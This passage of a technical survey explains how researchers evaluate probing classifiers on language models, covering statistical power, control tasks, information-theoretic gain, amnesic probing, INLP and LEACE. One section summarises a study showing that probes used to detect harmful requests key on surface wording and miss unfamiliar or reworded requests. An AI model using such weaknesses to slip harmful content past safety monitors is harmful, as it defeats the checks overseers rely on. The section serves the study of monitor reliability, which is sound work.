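The miscount of $|\mathcal{F}|$ doesn't affect the power simulations, which use only the probes' predictions on the test examples. If McNemar's test could usually separate BERT from its corrupted version with 256 test examples, that result holds regardless of the bound.

Another limitation is that Zhu and colleagues estimated power from the same predictions whose difference they wanted to test. Card and colleagues advise against this because it gives no information beyond the original test's p-value. If the difference arose by chance, sampling from those predictions would reproduce it as if it were real. The noise experiment is more convincing because the researchers created the difference themselves.

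The training and test sets also grew together, always in a ratio of four to one. A larger test set makes a given difference easier to detect, but a larger training set can change the difference itself. The experiment can't separate these effects, so the training sizes in the table are not minimum requirements for training a probe.

### Planning a comparison

A researcher can still use a pilot to choose the size of the test set. The pilot gives rough estimates of the difference in accuracy and of how often the two probes have the same outcome, and the researcher can then simulate the power for a range of plausible values. A two-point difference with 90% agreement requires about 2,000 test examples. For half that difference and BERT's vectors, the formula for training size gives about 960,000 examples as published and about 340 million with the correct count.

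It is best to fix the size of the main test set before collecting it. Zhu and colleagues suggest adding data until the comparison has enough power, but this can easily turn into adding data until the result is significant. Card and colleagues warn that adding data in this second way can always produce a significant result eventually. If the test examples are words, simulations should draw whole sentences, because words from the same sentence are not independent.

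McNemar's test compares two particular trained probes, and a different seed or training sample might change the result. So researchers should train each probe several times, with different seeds and on different subsamples of the data. When data are scarce, Zhu and colleagues suggest dividing them into six parts and running the experiment six times, testing on a different part each time, validating on another and training on the other four. The training sets overlap, so six similar results are weaker evidence than six independent ones. But if the models' ranking changes from run to run, a single significant test isn't enough to show which model is better.

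Comparing models by description length instead of accuracy still requires repeated runs. The variational probes in the same study usually gave every example the same label when the researchers used a uniform prior. With the online code, the result depended on the order of the examples, and early blocks sometimes took more bits to encode than they would have with a uniform code.

If a comparison finds no significant difference, it helps to report the smallest difference it could reliably have detected. Card and colleagues estimated this minimum at 1.6 and 1.0 points for the strongest models of the time on two GLUE tasks, which had test sets of 1,725 and 1,821 examples respectively.

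Kunz and Kuhlmann's advice to plot accuracy at several training-set sizes still applies, ideally with the spread between runs at each size. Using the same test examples at every training size prevents a growing test set from changing the comparison's statistical power.

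## Does the probe find the property or learn it?

More data and repeated runs can confirm that a probe scores 97%, but they can't show how much of that score comes from the probe's own training. A probe can get most tags right just by remembering one tag per word. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) tested a lookup table of the labels in the training data, which got 86% of English parts of speech right and 68% of the labels for relations such as subject and object.

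A flexible probe can also learn what combinations of words imply. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by memorising.

### A random label for every word

In a control task, each word type (a distinct word form, such as "walk") is randomly assigned one label, which it keeps in every context. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang drew the labels from the 45 real tags, at roughly their real frequencies. "Dog" might be labelled a preposition and "ran" a plural noun. The labels follow no grammatical pattern, so the probe has to identify each word from its vector and memorise its label. It can only guess the labels of words that were not in its training data.

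Their second task was to find each word's parent in the dependency tree. In the control version, each word type gets one of three rules at random: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

A probe's selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}.$$

The probes were trained on ELMo's first contextual layer, using 39,832 newspaper sentences. The bilinear probe in the table adapts the linear probe to pairs of words by scoring each pair with a single learned matrix.

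| Probe | Tags, real | Tags, control | Selectivity | Parents, real | Parents, control | Selectivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 | – | – | – |
| Bilinear | – | – | – | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |
| Perceptron, two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 | 93.9% | 92.0% | 1.9 |

For part-of-speech tagging, replacing the linear probe with a one-layer perceptron raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so the extra flexibility mainly helped the probe memorise. Choosing a probe is harder for dependencies, where the perceptrons were 3 to 5 points more accurate than the bilinear probe. Hewitt and Liang infer that ELMo holds some information about syntax trees that a bilinear probe can't extract, and accept that a perceptron may sometimes be the better choice.

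Low selectivity shows that a probe could have reached its score by memorising, but not that it did. The probes' errors give some evidence. The perceptron often mistook singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plural proper nouns. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the perceptron detected signs of a plural and signs of a name separately, then combined them into a distinction that ELMo had not made.

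### Smaller probes and smaller training sets

The perceptrons in the table had 1,000 units in each hidden layer. With only 10 units, the one-layer perceptron still tagged 97.2% of words correctly, while its accuracy on random tags fell from 92.8% to 80.6%. Restricting the linear probe to ten directions in the vector raised its selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0 and lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the usual probes are much larger than they need to be.

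Training on 10% or 1% of the sentences also made part-of-speech probes more selective, but for dependencies, smaller training sets substantially lowered accuracy on the real task. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, worked better for dependencies. It raised the one-layer perceptron's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 and lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points.

Dropout was the most popular way of restraining a probe, but it did not reliably help perceptrons. At a rate of 0.4, it slightly lowered their selectivity on part-of-speech tagging, but it raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7, well above the 7.9 that Hewitt and Liang got from the setting they picked by hand. (Their text gives 16.7 as the figure without dropout, but their results table shows 6.6.) No setting makes every probe selective, so researchers have to check each probe.

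### Which ELMo layer is better at parts of speech?

Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo's two contextual layers with an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's word vectors.

| Representation | Tags, linear probe | Selectivity | Parents, bilinear probe | Selectivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3% | 20.6 | 79.9% | −4.3 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 26.0 | 89.7% | 6.7 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 31.4 | 84.5% | 6.2 |

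On part-of-speech tagging, the layer 1 probe is 0.6 points more accurate, but the layer 2 probe is 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from layer 1, which is closer to the word vectors, so more of its probe's accuracy may come from word identity. They describe layer 2 as more selective with every probe, but this isn't true of the bilinear probe.

This reversal comes almost entirely from the control task, on which the linear probe scored 71.2% with layer 1 and 65.2% with layer 2. A layer can gain selectivity just by making words harder to identify, so the reversal doesn't show that layer 2 encodes parts of speech better.

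The same figures count against Hewitt and Liang's claim that only the probe can learn a control task. Both layers had the same type of probe, so the six-point difference must come from the representations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the claim. Its method, which prompts the language model for the tags instead of training a separate classifier, still scored 74.5% on random tags.

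In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) compared the layers more directly. They gave one probe a word's context-free vector and its vector from the layer under study, and another probe the context-free vector and zeros. The difference in performance measures what the layer adds to the word's identity. For coarse parts of speech, layer 1 added 0.22 bits and layer 2 added 0.20. When the probe received only the layer's vector, the gains over the context-free vector were 0.20 and 0.16 bits. Layer 1 was ahead in both comparisons, but about half of its 0.04-bit lead in the second was due to information that the context-free vectors already held.

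### The case for the strongest probe

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues argue against restricting the search to simple probes. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, so the best probe is the one with the lowest loss, however complex it is. They therefore see no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the property, and they call Hewitt and Liang's question a false dichotomy.

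They also object to the design of control tasks. A control task gives a word like "love" the same random label every time, which removes the ambiguity that makes real tagging difficult. The ideal solution to such a task is a lookup table with no learned weights. Selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. They reply to the example of names like "Environmental Systems" that the perceptron made fewer errors overall, so a weaker probe would mislead researchers more often.

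Their alternative leaves the labels alone and changes the representation. A control function $c$ removes something from the vector $\mathbf{h}$, and the gain is the information about the property $\mathbf{z}$ that disappears:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(\mathbf{z};\mathbf{h}) - I(\mathbf{z};c(\mathbf{h})).$$

In their experiments, $c$ replaced BERT's vector for a word with one that ignores context, so the gain estimates what the context contributes. English had one of the clearest results for both part-of-speech tags and dependency labels. Its part-of-speech tags had 3.61 bits of uncertainty. BERT's vectors left 0.23 bits and static fastText vectors left 0.39, so the gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. For dependency labels, the gain was 0.55 bits (12%), the highest of the eleven languages.

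They accept the theory's awkward consequence that a perfect probe would measure a fact about English and nothing about BERT, since BERT's vectors in theory hold all the syntactic information in the sentence. They recommend research on how easily a probe can extract information, which is what the advocates of simple probes had wanted to know. Hewitt and colleagues conclude from the same argument that mutual information is the wrong target, and measure only the information that a chosen family of probes can extract.

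### Do the two controls agree?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues had dismissed. They split a probe's expected loss into three parts:

$$\text{loss} = H(\mathbf{z}) - I(\mathbf{z};\mathbf{h}) + \text{KL},$$

where the last term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's predictions are from the true probabilities. They argue that a low loss can come either from a representation rich in information or from a probe that has learned the task well. But the KL term is never negative, so a good fit can't make up for missing information. A very low loss requires both.

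They also show that selectivity and gain, when both are calculated from losses, have errors of the same form. Each error is the KL term on the real task minus the KL term on the control, plus at most a constant. If the randomisation is complete, the two criteria differ only by terms that don't depend on the representation. But neither original method randomises completely, because Hewitt and Liang's random labels still depend on the word, and so do the context-free vectors that Pimentel and colleagues used.

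Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes on multilingual BERT with over 10,000 settings and ranked the settings by selectivity and by gain. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. They call this high agreement because the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion correlated about as weakly, at 0.06 to 0.18. It seems more natural to conclude that these measures all give quite different rankings of the probes. Belinkov nevertheless reports selectivity and gain as almost equivalent in theory and in practice.

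### Trading accuracy against complexity

*Pareto Probing* argues that accuracy and simplicity are both poor goals on their own. A researcher who pursues only accuracy ends up building the best possible tagger, while one who pursues only simplicity ends up preferring one-hot vectors, which identify each word directly by giving it its own position. With linear probes on Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot and fastText vectors both beat BERT on part of speech at every level of complexity.

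The proposed solution is to train many probes, plot their accuracy against their complexity, and keep the Pareto-optimal ones, those that no other probe beats on both measures. The area under the curve they form is the representation's score. Complexity can mean the size of a linear probe's weights, the number of directions it uses, or how well a probe memorises training examples with shuffled labels. Unlike a control task, shuffling can give the same word different labels in different places.

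On part of speech, simple probes did about as well as complex ones, so the curves showed little. The researchers attribute this to the task and recommend predicting whole dependency trees instead. On that task, the area for English was 0.57 with BERT, 0.40 with fastText and 0.32 with one-hot vectors. BERT was also ahead in three of the other four languages, but in Marathi it scored 0.25 to fastText's 0.27.

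Plotting the trade-off avoids an arbitrary choice of one probe, but researchers must still choose a complexity measure. The paper calls that choice a "very open problem" and notes that it affects how much linguistic structure researchers will find.

### Different questions need different probes

Much of the dispute is about what probing is supposed to measure. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) sorts the positions by their aims. The table adds each position's assumptions.

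| Question | Probe | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| What could the network's final layer read? | Linear | The final layer is linear, and earlier layers prepare information for it |
| How much information is there? | The strongest available | The effort of extraction doesn't matter |
| How easy is the information to extract? | The simplest that performs well | Researchers can agree on a measure of ease |
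| How much could one component extract? | A copy of that component | The researcher has picked the relevant component |

The case for linear probes goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They claimed only that their probes measure how well a linear boundary separates the classes at each layer. A linear probe shows less about a middle layer than about the last one, because the later layers are nonlinear and could extract information that the probe misses.

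Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues added the last row themselves. They built a probe with the same form as one of BERT's attention heads and trained it to predict dependency trees. By their estimate, an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its tree, and the probe extracted 28.0 of them from BERT's seventh layer. It extracted much less from an untrained BERT. But BERT's own attention heads produced nothing that closely resembled the trees, so the result shows that a head could extract this information but leaves open whether any of BERT's heads does.

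Many researchers compromise. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) cites both sides and uses a perceptron with one hidden layer of 50 units. Description length, which Voita and Titov proposed, is another compromise.

### Control tasks for sentences

Control tasks suit properties of words, but Belinkov remarks that it is less clear how to extend them to sentences. Most sentences don't recur as words do, so if each one gets a random label, a probe can memorise the training set perfectly and still have to guess on new sentences. Control accuracy then stays at chance, which makes every probe look selective.

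One solution is to attach the random labels to something that does recur. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this with positions in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before an answer. Its probes predict whether patching a hidden state from that reasoning into another run will succeed. Success is more common at early positions, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. In one control, all states at a position share a random label. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, to test whether the probe can tell success from failure using more than position. All 50 of the main probes beat this second control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

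*Refit the Probe* (2026) trained control probes after shuffling whole series of labels between sequences. These probes scored no better than a baseline that uses only position. On a task with nested brackets, for example, they scored 24%, while the real probes reached 100%. This rules out position as the explanation for the real probes' accuracy, but it is a weak test of the probe's capacity to memorise, because the shuffled labels gave it nothing it could reuse on new sequences.

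### Probes that learn surface cues

A control task only tests for the shortcut it was designed to imitate, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* goes too far when it presents high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. A simple, selective and accurate probe can still be predicting a different feature that correlates with the property in the probing dataset. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues that it is hard to train any classifier that ignores such features.

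Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to detect harmful requests to language models, using the last layer's vector for the final token of each request. The harmful examples came from one dataset and the harmless ones from another. On held-out requests from the same two datasets, the probes were at least 98% accurate across models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

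They then tested the probes on unfamiliar datasets. The probes correctly classified between 0% and 31% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, between 0.4% and 43% of those in AdvBench, and between 79% and 95% of the harmless instructions in Dolly. They evidently classified most unfamiliar text as harmless, whether or not it was.

Wang and colleagues compared the probes with Naive Bayes classifiers that receive only n-grams (single words and short runs of neighbouring words). On familiar data, these classifiers scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. Since surface wording was usually enough to separate the datasets almost perfectly, a high score on familiar data is no evidence that a probe has found anything deeper. The comparison doesn't prove that the probes relied on the same wording, and Wang and colleagues didn't report how the n-gram classifiers did on unfamiliar data.

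In a second, more direct test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of the rewritten harmless requests correctly. Logistic regression and a small perceptron failed in the same way as the original classifier, so using a different probe would not have solved the problem.

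When GPT-4o paraphrased the rewritten requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Wang and colleagues take this to confirm that the probes had learned the typical phrasing of harmful instructions. This is weaker evidence than the previous result, because the probes tended to label unfamiliar text harmless anyway. The probes were also sensitive to individual words, and labeled 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process, as harmful.

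When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models directly whether requests were safe, they were right at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets, including HarmBench and AdvBench. The probes' failure on those two datasets is therefore poor evidence that the models don't distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones.

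## Does the model use what a probe can decode?

A probe can also recover a property that the model gets wrong in its output. In 2017, Vanmassenhove, Du and Way trained a classifier on the sentence vectors of a translation network and recovered the tense about 90% of the time, but the network's translations had the right tense only 79% of the time. Belinkov and Glass discuss this result together with one by Cífka and Bojar (2018), who compared several translation networks and found a negative correlation between translation quality and probe scores. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) reports that, in an LSTM trained to restore Basque word endings, probes could largely recover the information needed for the right ending even when the network predicted the wrong one.

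Other results are more favourable to probing. Belinkov reports that Lovering and colleagues (2021) used description length to measure how easily a probe could extract a property. They found that the model's predictions were consistent with the property more often when it was easier to extract.

None of these comparisons can settle whether a network uses a property. If both tense figures come from the same sentences, the probe and the translation were both right in at least 69% of them, because 90 + 79 − 100 = 69. The network might have relied on the encoded tense throughout and sometimes failed to carry it into the translation, or it might have chosen tenses from other cues, such as the word "yesterday". Perfect agreement would be just as ambiguous, since the probe and the output could both depend on a third feature. A correlation across networks or properties also doesn't show what any one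 network does with one property. Only an intervention, which changes the representation and checks the output, can show whether the network uses the property.

### Correcting an LSTM's mistakes

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, tested an LSTM language model on subject–verb agreement in sentences where other nouns stood between the subject and the verb. They trained probes to predict the verb's number from the second layer's hidden states. The probes were right 90% of the time when the model preferred the correct verb and 62% of the time when it preferred the wrong one. In the sentences the model got wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared.

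They therefore intervened at the subject. They paused the LSTM, compared the probe's prediction with the correct number, and moved the activations slightly in the direction that would reduce the probe's error:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{h}},$$

where $L$ is the error and $\eta$, the step size, was 0.5. They did this to the hidden state and the memory cell (the LSTM's longer-term store) in both layers, then let the network process the rest of the sentence.

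After the intervention, agreement accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. The test set has 41 ordinary sentences and nine nonsense versions of each, so the gains are three ordinary sentences and 18 nonsense ones. One of the corrected sentences begins "An official estimate issued in 2003". The model had scored "suggest" slightly higher than "suggests" as the next word, and after the intervention it scored "suggests" clearly higher. The scores of the earlier words barely changed.

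This method can't improve a model in practice, because it needs the correct answer in advance. But it gives good evidence of use, because a change that raises a network's accuracy probably acted on something the network uses, whereas almost any damage can lower accuracy. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that their probes had picked up features that the LSTM uses, and the result supports this. However, the test was small, and they didn't compare the correction with equally large changes in random directions or towards the wrong number.

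### Removing a property step by step

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, took the opposite approach. If a model uses a property, then removing the property from its representations should make the model worse at its task. They removed properties with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works like this:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Take the probe's weights as directions that carry the property.
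3. Project every representation onto the space perpendicular to those directions.
4. Train a new probe on the projected representations, and repeat until the probe is within one point of the majority baseline.

For a single direction $\mathbf{w}$ of length 1, the projection is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{w}.$$

Suppose a representation has only two numbers. The first is positive for past tense and negative for present, and the second is positive for a plural subject and negative for a singular one. A past-tense sentence with a plural subject might have the vector (1, 0.5). If the probe for tense learns the direction (1, 0), the projection turns this vector into (0, 0.5), which still encodes the plural subject but not the tense.

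Suppose that past-tense sentences in the probing dataset have plural subjects more often than present-tense ones. A second probe could then use the remaining information about grammatical number to predict tense more accurately than always guessing the more common tense. INLP would remove the direction (0, 1) as well, and every vector would become (0, 0). The model would then fail at any task, even if it had never used tense.

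Elazar and colleagues used two controls against this kind of error. In the first, they removed the same number of random directions, to check that the damage didn't come from losing directions in general. In the second, they gave the model the correct labels as extra input and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property probably caused the damage.

### What happened to BERT's predictions

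They applied the method to BERT's last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before any removal, BERT's accuracy was 94% when it could see the word it had to predict, and 57% to 58% when the word was masked, as in pre-training.

| Property | Probe accuracy (majority baseline) | Visible word, property removed | Visible word, random removal | Masked word, property removed | Masked word, random removal |
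|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dependency labels | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 57.3% |

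Phrase boundaries are the paper's best example of a property that is decodable but apparently not used. For visible words, a probe's accuracy in finding them was about 25 points above the majority baseline, yet removing them slightly improved BERT's predictions of those words. This result applies only to the last step, in which BERT turns its final vectors into words. In the masked setting, the middle layers were the most important for phrase boundaries, so BERT may use the boundaries earlier but not at the end.

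Elazar and colleagues also report that a property's probe accuracy did not correlate with its importance for word prediction. The rank correlation was 0.085, but it comes from just six properties, too few to rule out a substantial relation. The number of directions INLP removed ranged from 22 for the ends of phrases to 738 for dependency labels, and Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to say which property matters most.

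The results for dependency labels are the weakest. In the masked setting, INLP removed 820 directions from vectors of only 768 numbers. Targeted and random removal then gave the same accuracy, apparently because nothing was left in either case. The second control, giving the labels back, also failed for this property. It raised accuracy on visible words to only 73.8%, compared with 92.7% for fine parts of speech and 97.3% for coarse ones. Even the higher figures slightly overstate the recovery, since extra labels and retraining improved an undamaged BERT by 3 to 4 points.

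Removing coarse part-of-speech information cut BERT's accuracy in predicting masked words by 74 points for conjunctions and 66 for determiners such as "the", but by only 9 for nouns and 12 for verbs. BERT often replaced grammatical words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate". This pattern makes sense if the model uses part of speech to decide that a position needs a grammatical word, since there are few of those to choose from.

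They then removed properties from earlier layers and found that later layers could often recover them. When they removed coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the input words visible, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. INLP removes only what a linear probe can find, and the next layers can rebuild the property from what remains. So if removing a property at an early layer leaves BERT's predictions intact, the model may still have used that property.

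A property also did not always matter in the layers where it was easy to decode. For masked words, removing coarse parts of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could decode them accurately only towards the last layers. Belinkov reports that Tamkin and colleagues (2020) randomised the weights of particular layers before fine-tuning and similarly found that the features that mattered for fine-tuning were not always the ones with high probe scores.

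### Two other interventions

Feder and colleagues (2021) developed CausaLM, which uses adversarial training to remove a property from a language model and a second classifier to help the model keep related properties. Belinkov reports that they could use this method to accurately estimate a property's effect on downstream tasks. But the method changes the model's weights, so it gives less direct evidence about how the original model worked.

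Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) used a probe's gradient, as Giulianelli and colleagues had done, and left the model's weights unchanged. They moved representations towards a different value of a property, such as a different grammatical structure, and called the results counterfactual representations. This intervention shows how the output responds to a different value of the property, which is more specific than a general loss of accuracy.

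### Can removal make an unused property look used?

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma argue that INLP can damage a model that never used the probed property. The probe may learn a direction that mixes the property with other information, so removing that direction removes some of the other information too.

In the two-number example, suppose the tense probe learns the direction (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0). Two sentences with plural subjects then change as follows.

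| Sentence | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Past tense, plural subject | (1, 0.5) | (0.12, −0.16) |
| Present tense, plural subject | (−1, 0.5) | (−0.6, 0.8) |

A later layer that uses only the second number originally produced the same output for both sentences. After the projection, it classifies the first subject as singular and the second as plural. Its accuracy falls, and its output now depends on tense.

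Kumar and colleagues prove that a slanted direction can arise even when the right features predict the property perfectly. Their proof covers linear probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the boundary and the closest training examples. If a second feature also separates those closest examples, using it widens the margin, so the probe gives it some weight.

They tested this on classifiers whose training data had only one value of the unwanted property, much like the control datasets of Ravichander and colleagues. One classifier decided whether a hypothesis contradicted its premise, and the property to remove was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". After enough rounds of INLP, the classifier guessed at random whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the removal data. On two Twitter datasets with such correlations, accuracy fell below 60%.

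Such training doesn't teach a classifier to ignore the property, so some of these classifiers may have relied on it more than Kumar and colleagues assume. Their synthetic task is more convincing because they could change the property in the text and measure the response directly. The classifier had to detect number words such as "fifteen", and the property to remove was sentence length. When the two were strongly correlated, stopping INLP when accuracy first fell left a classifier whose predicted probability changed by about 25 percentage points with sentence length, more than before the removal.

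"Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection" (Kumar et al., 2022) concludes that amnesic probing, which removes a property from a model's representations and measures the drop in task accuracy, will falsely indicate that the model uses the property. The paper's main tests measure only this drop and leave out the controls of Elazar and colleagues. One control removes random directions for comparison, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem. If a probe relies partly on task features, removing its directions damages those features much more selectively than removing random ones. A better control gives the model the property's labels back and checks whether accuracy recovers, although it also retrains the output layer, which can repair unrelated damage.

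### Removing as little as possible

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) gives an exact condition for removing a property's linearly decodable information from a representation. Under cross-entropy and other convex loss functions, no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if, and only if, the average representation is the same for every value of the property. The "if" direction has a short proof. Replacing each vector with the average of its class never raises a linear probe's expected loss under these functions. If all the class averages are equal, the probe then receives the same vector every time and can only make a constant guess.

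This condition makes repeated training of probes unnecessary. A simpler method called mean projection removes the directions in which the class averages differ. LEACE also equalises the averages, but with the smallest possible change to the representations:

$$r(\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{W}^{+}\mathbf{P}\,\mathbf{W}(\mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol{\mu}).$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average vector. The matrix $\mathbf{W}$ rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, $\mathbf{P}$ picks out the directions that correlate with the property, and $\mathbf{W}^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. "Smallest" means the lowest average squared distance between the old and new vectors.

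The guarantee does not cover non-linear probes. Suppose that one number in the representation is always 0 for singular subjects, but is −1 for half of plural subjects and 1 for the other half. Both averages are 0, but a non-linear probe can tell the two apart perfectly, and so could a later non-linear layer. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can carry information about how examples rank. If one class always scores 0 and the other scores −1 three-quarters of the time and 3 otherwise, both average 0, yet a member of the first class outranks a member of the second in 75% of pairs.

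LEACE also can't fully separate properties that are correlated in the data. If past-tense sentences have plural subjects more often than present-tense ones, the average representations of the two groups also differ along the direction that encodes number. Equalising those averages to remove tense therefore changes some information about number too. LEACE keeps this damage small, but a drop in accuracy could still come from the change to number.

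### How complete and selective are the interventions?

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both the incomplete removal and the side effects. They used BERT and sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", in which the masked verb must agree with "boy". Each intervention was meant to change or remove the subject's grammatical number in BERT's vectors. Separately trained "validation probes" then predicted the number of the subject and of the other noun from the edited vectors.

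Completeness measures how close the prediction for the subject comes to the intended result. If an intervention is meant to switch singular to plural, the validation probe should be certain of plural. If it is meant to remove number, the probe should give each option a probability of 50%. Selectivity measures how little the prediction for "keys" changes. It is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name. Both run from 0 to 1, and reliability is their harmonic mean:

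$$R = \frac{2CS}{C+S}.$$

The table gives the scores on BERT's last layer for four of the six methods, at their most reliable settings.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AlterRep | Moves vectors across INLP's boundaries to the other value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Follows the gradient of a non-linear probe to the other value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
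| INLP | Removes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the property from as few directions as possible | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method was reliable at every layer. The gradient methods did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in the last three. Making an intervention stronger also eventually made it less selective. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that this is expected in theory, because a more powerful intervention can also do more collateral damage.

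INLP's low completeness may partly reflect how the validation probes were trained. AlterRep uses the same linear classifiers as INLP, so these had evidently found relevant directions. Canby and colleagues suggest that the validation probes may respond unpredictably to a vector with no number, because they were trained only on ordinary vectors, in which a subject is always singular or plural. INLP is designed for a different test, in which a new linear probe is trained on the edited vectors and should fail. Completeness is still relevant, because BERT's later layers are also fixed and have never processed vectors without number.

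AlterRep provides strong evidence that BERT uses the subject's number. BERT chose the correct verb 98.6% of the time before the intervention, but its accuracy fell almost to zero under most of AlterRep's settings. General damage would more likely have reduced it to 50%. Switching the number of "boy" evidently made BERT choose the other verb form, which supports the conclusion that Giulianelli and colleagues had reached for an LSTM. AlterRep was not fully selective, so a change to "keys" may have contributed.

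*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied the same measures to two newer language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. Its own method reached perfect completeness and was more reliable than AlterRep and two gradient methods in nearly every test. The comparison did not include removal methods.

### Which findings of amnesic probing survive?

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiments on BERT for three of the six properties and compared INLP with the two newer methods. The table shows how often BERT predicted a visible word correctly after removal. Before any removal, it did so 94.1% of the time.

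| Method | Dependency labels, removed | Random | Fine parts of speech, removed | Random | Coarse parts of speech, removed | Random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| INLP, original | 7.1% | 12.3% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| INLP, repeated | 8.7% | 4.7% | 14.6% | 4.9% | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 94.0% | 65.4% | 93.9% | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 93.7% | 71.0% | 94.0% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

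When they repeated INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for dependency labels and fine parts of speech. By the original rule, this gives no evidence that BERT uses either property. For fine parts of speech, the original experiment had found that targeted removal did more damage, by 44 points.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to chance factors in INLP, such as the probes' starting weights, which affect how many rounds it needs. For fine-grained parts of speech, INLP removed 765 directions in their run and 585 in the original.

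The random control also destroys more of the representation than INLP does, even though both remove the same number of directions. Random directions hardly ever overlap, so removing 765 of them from a vector of 768 numbers leaves almost nothing. INLP's directions overlap a great deal, so removing 738 of them for dependency labels in the masked setting reduced the number of independent dimensions by only 425. The random control is therefore close to useless when INLP needs many rounds.

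Mean projection and LEACE avoid this problem because they remove only 41, 45 and 12 directions for the three properties. Removing the properties lowered accuracy every time, while removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. Accuracy recovered to about 97% when the researchers gave the labels back and retrained the output layer. The results were similar for masked words.

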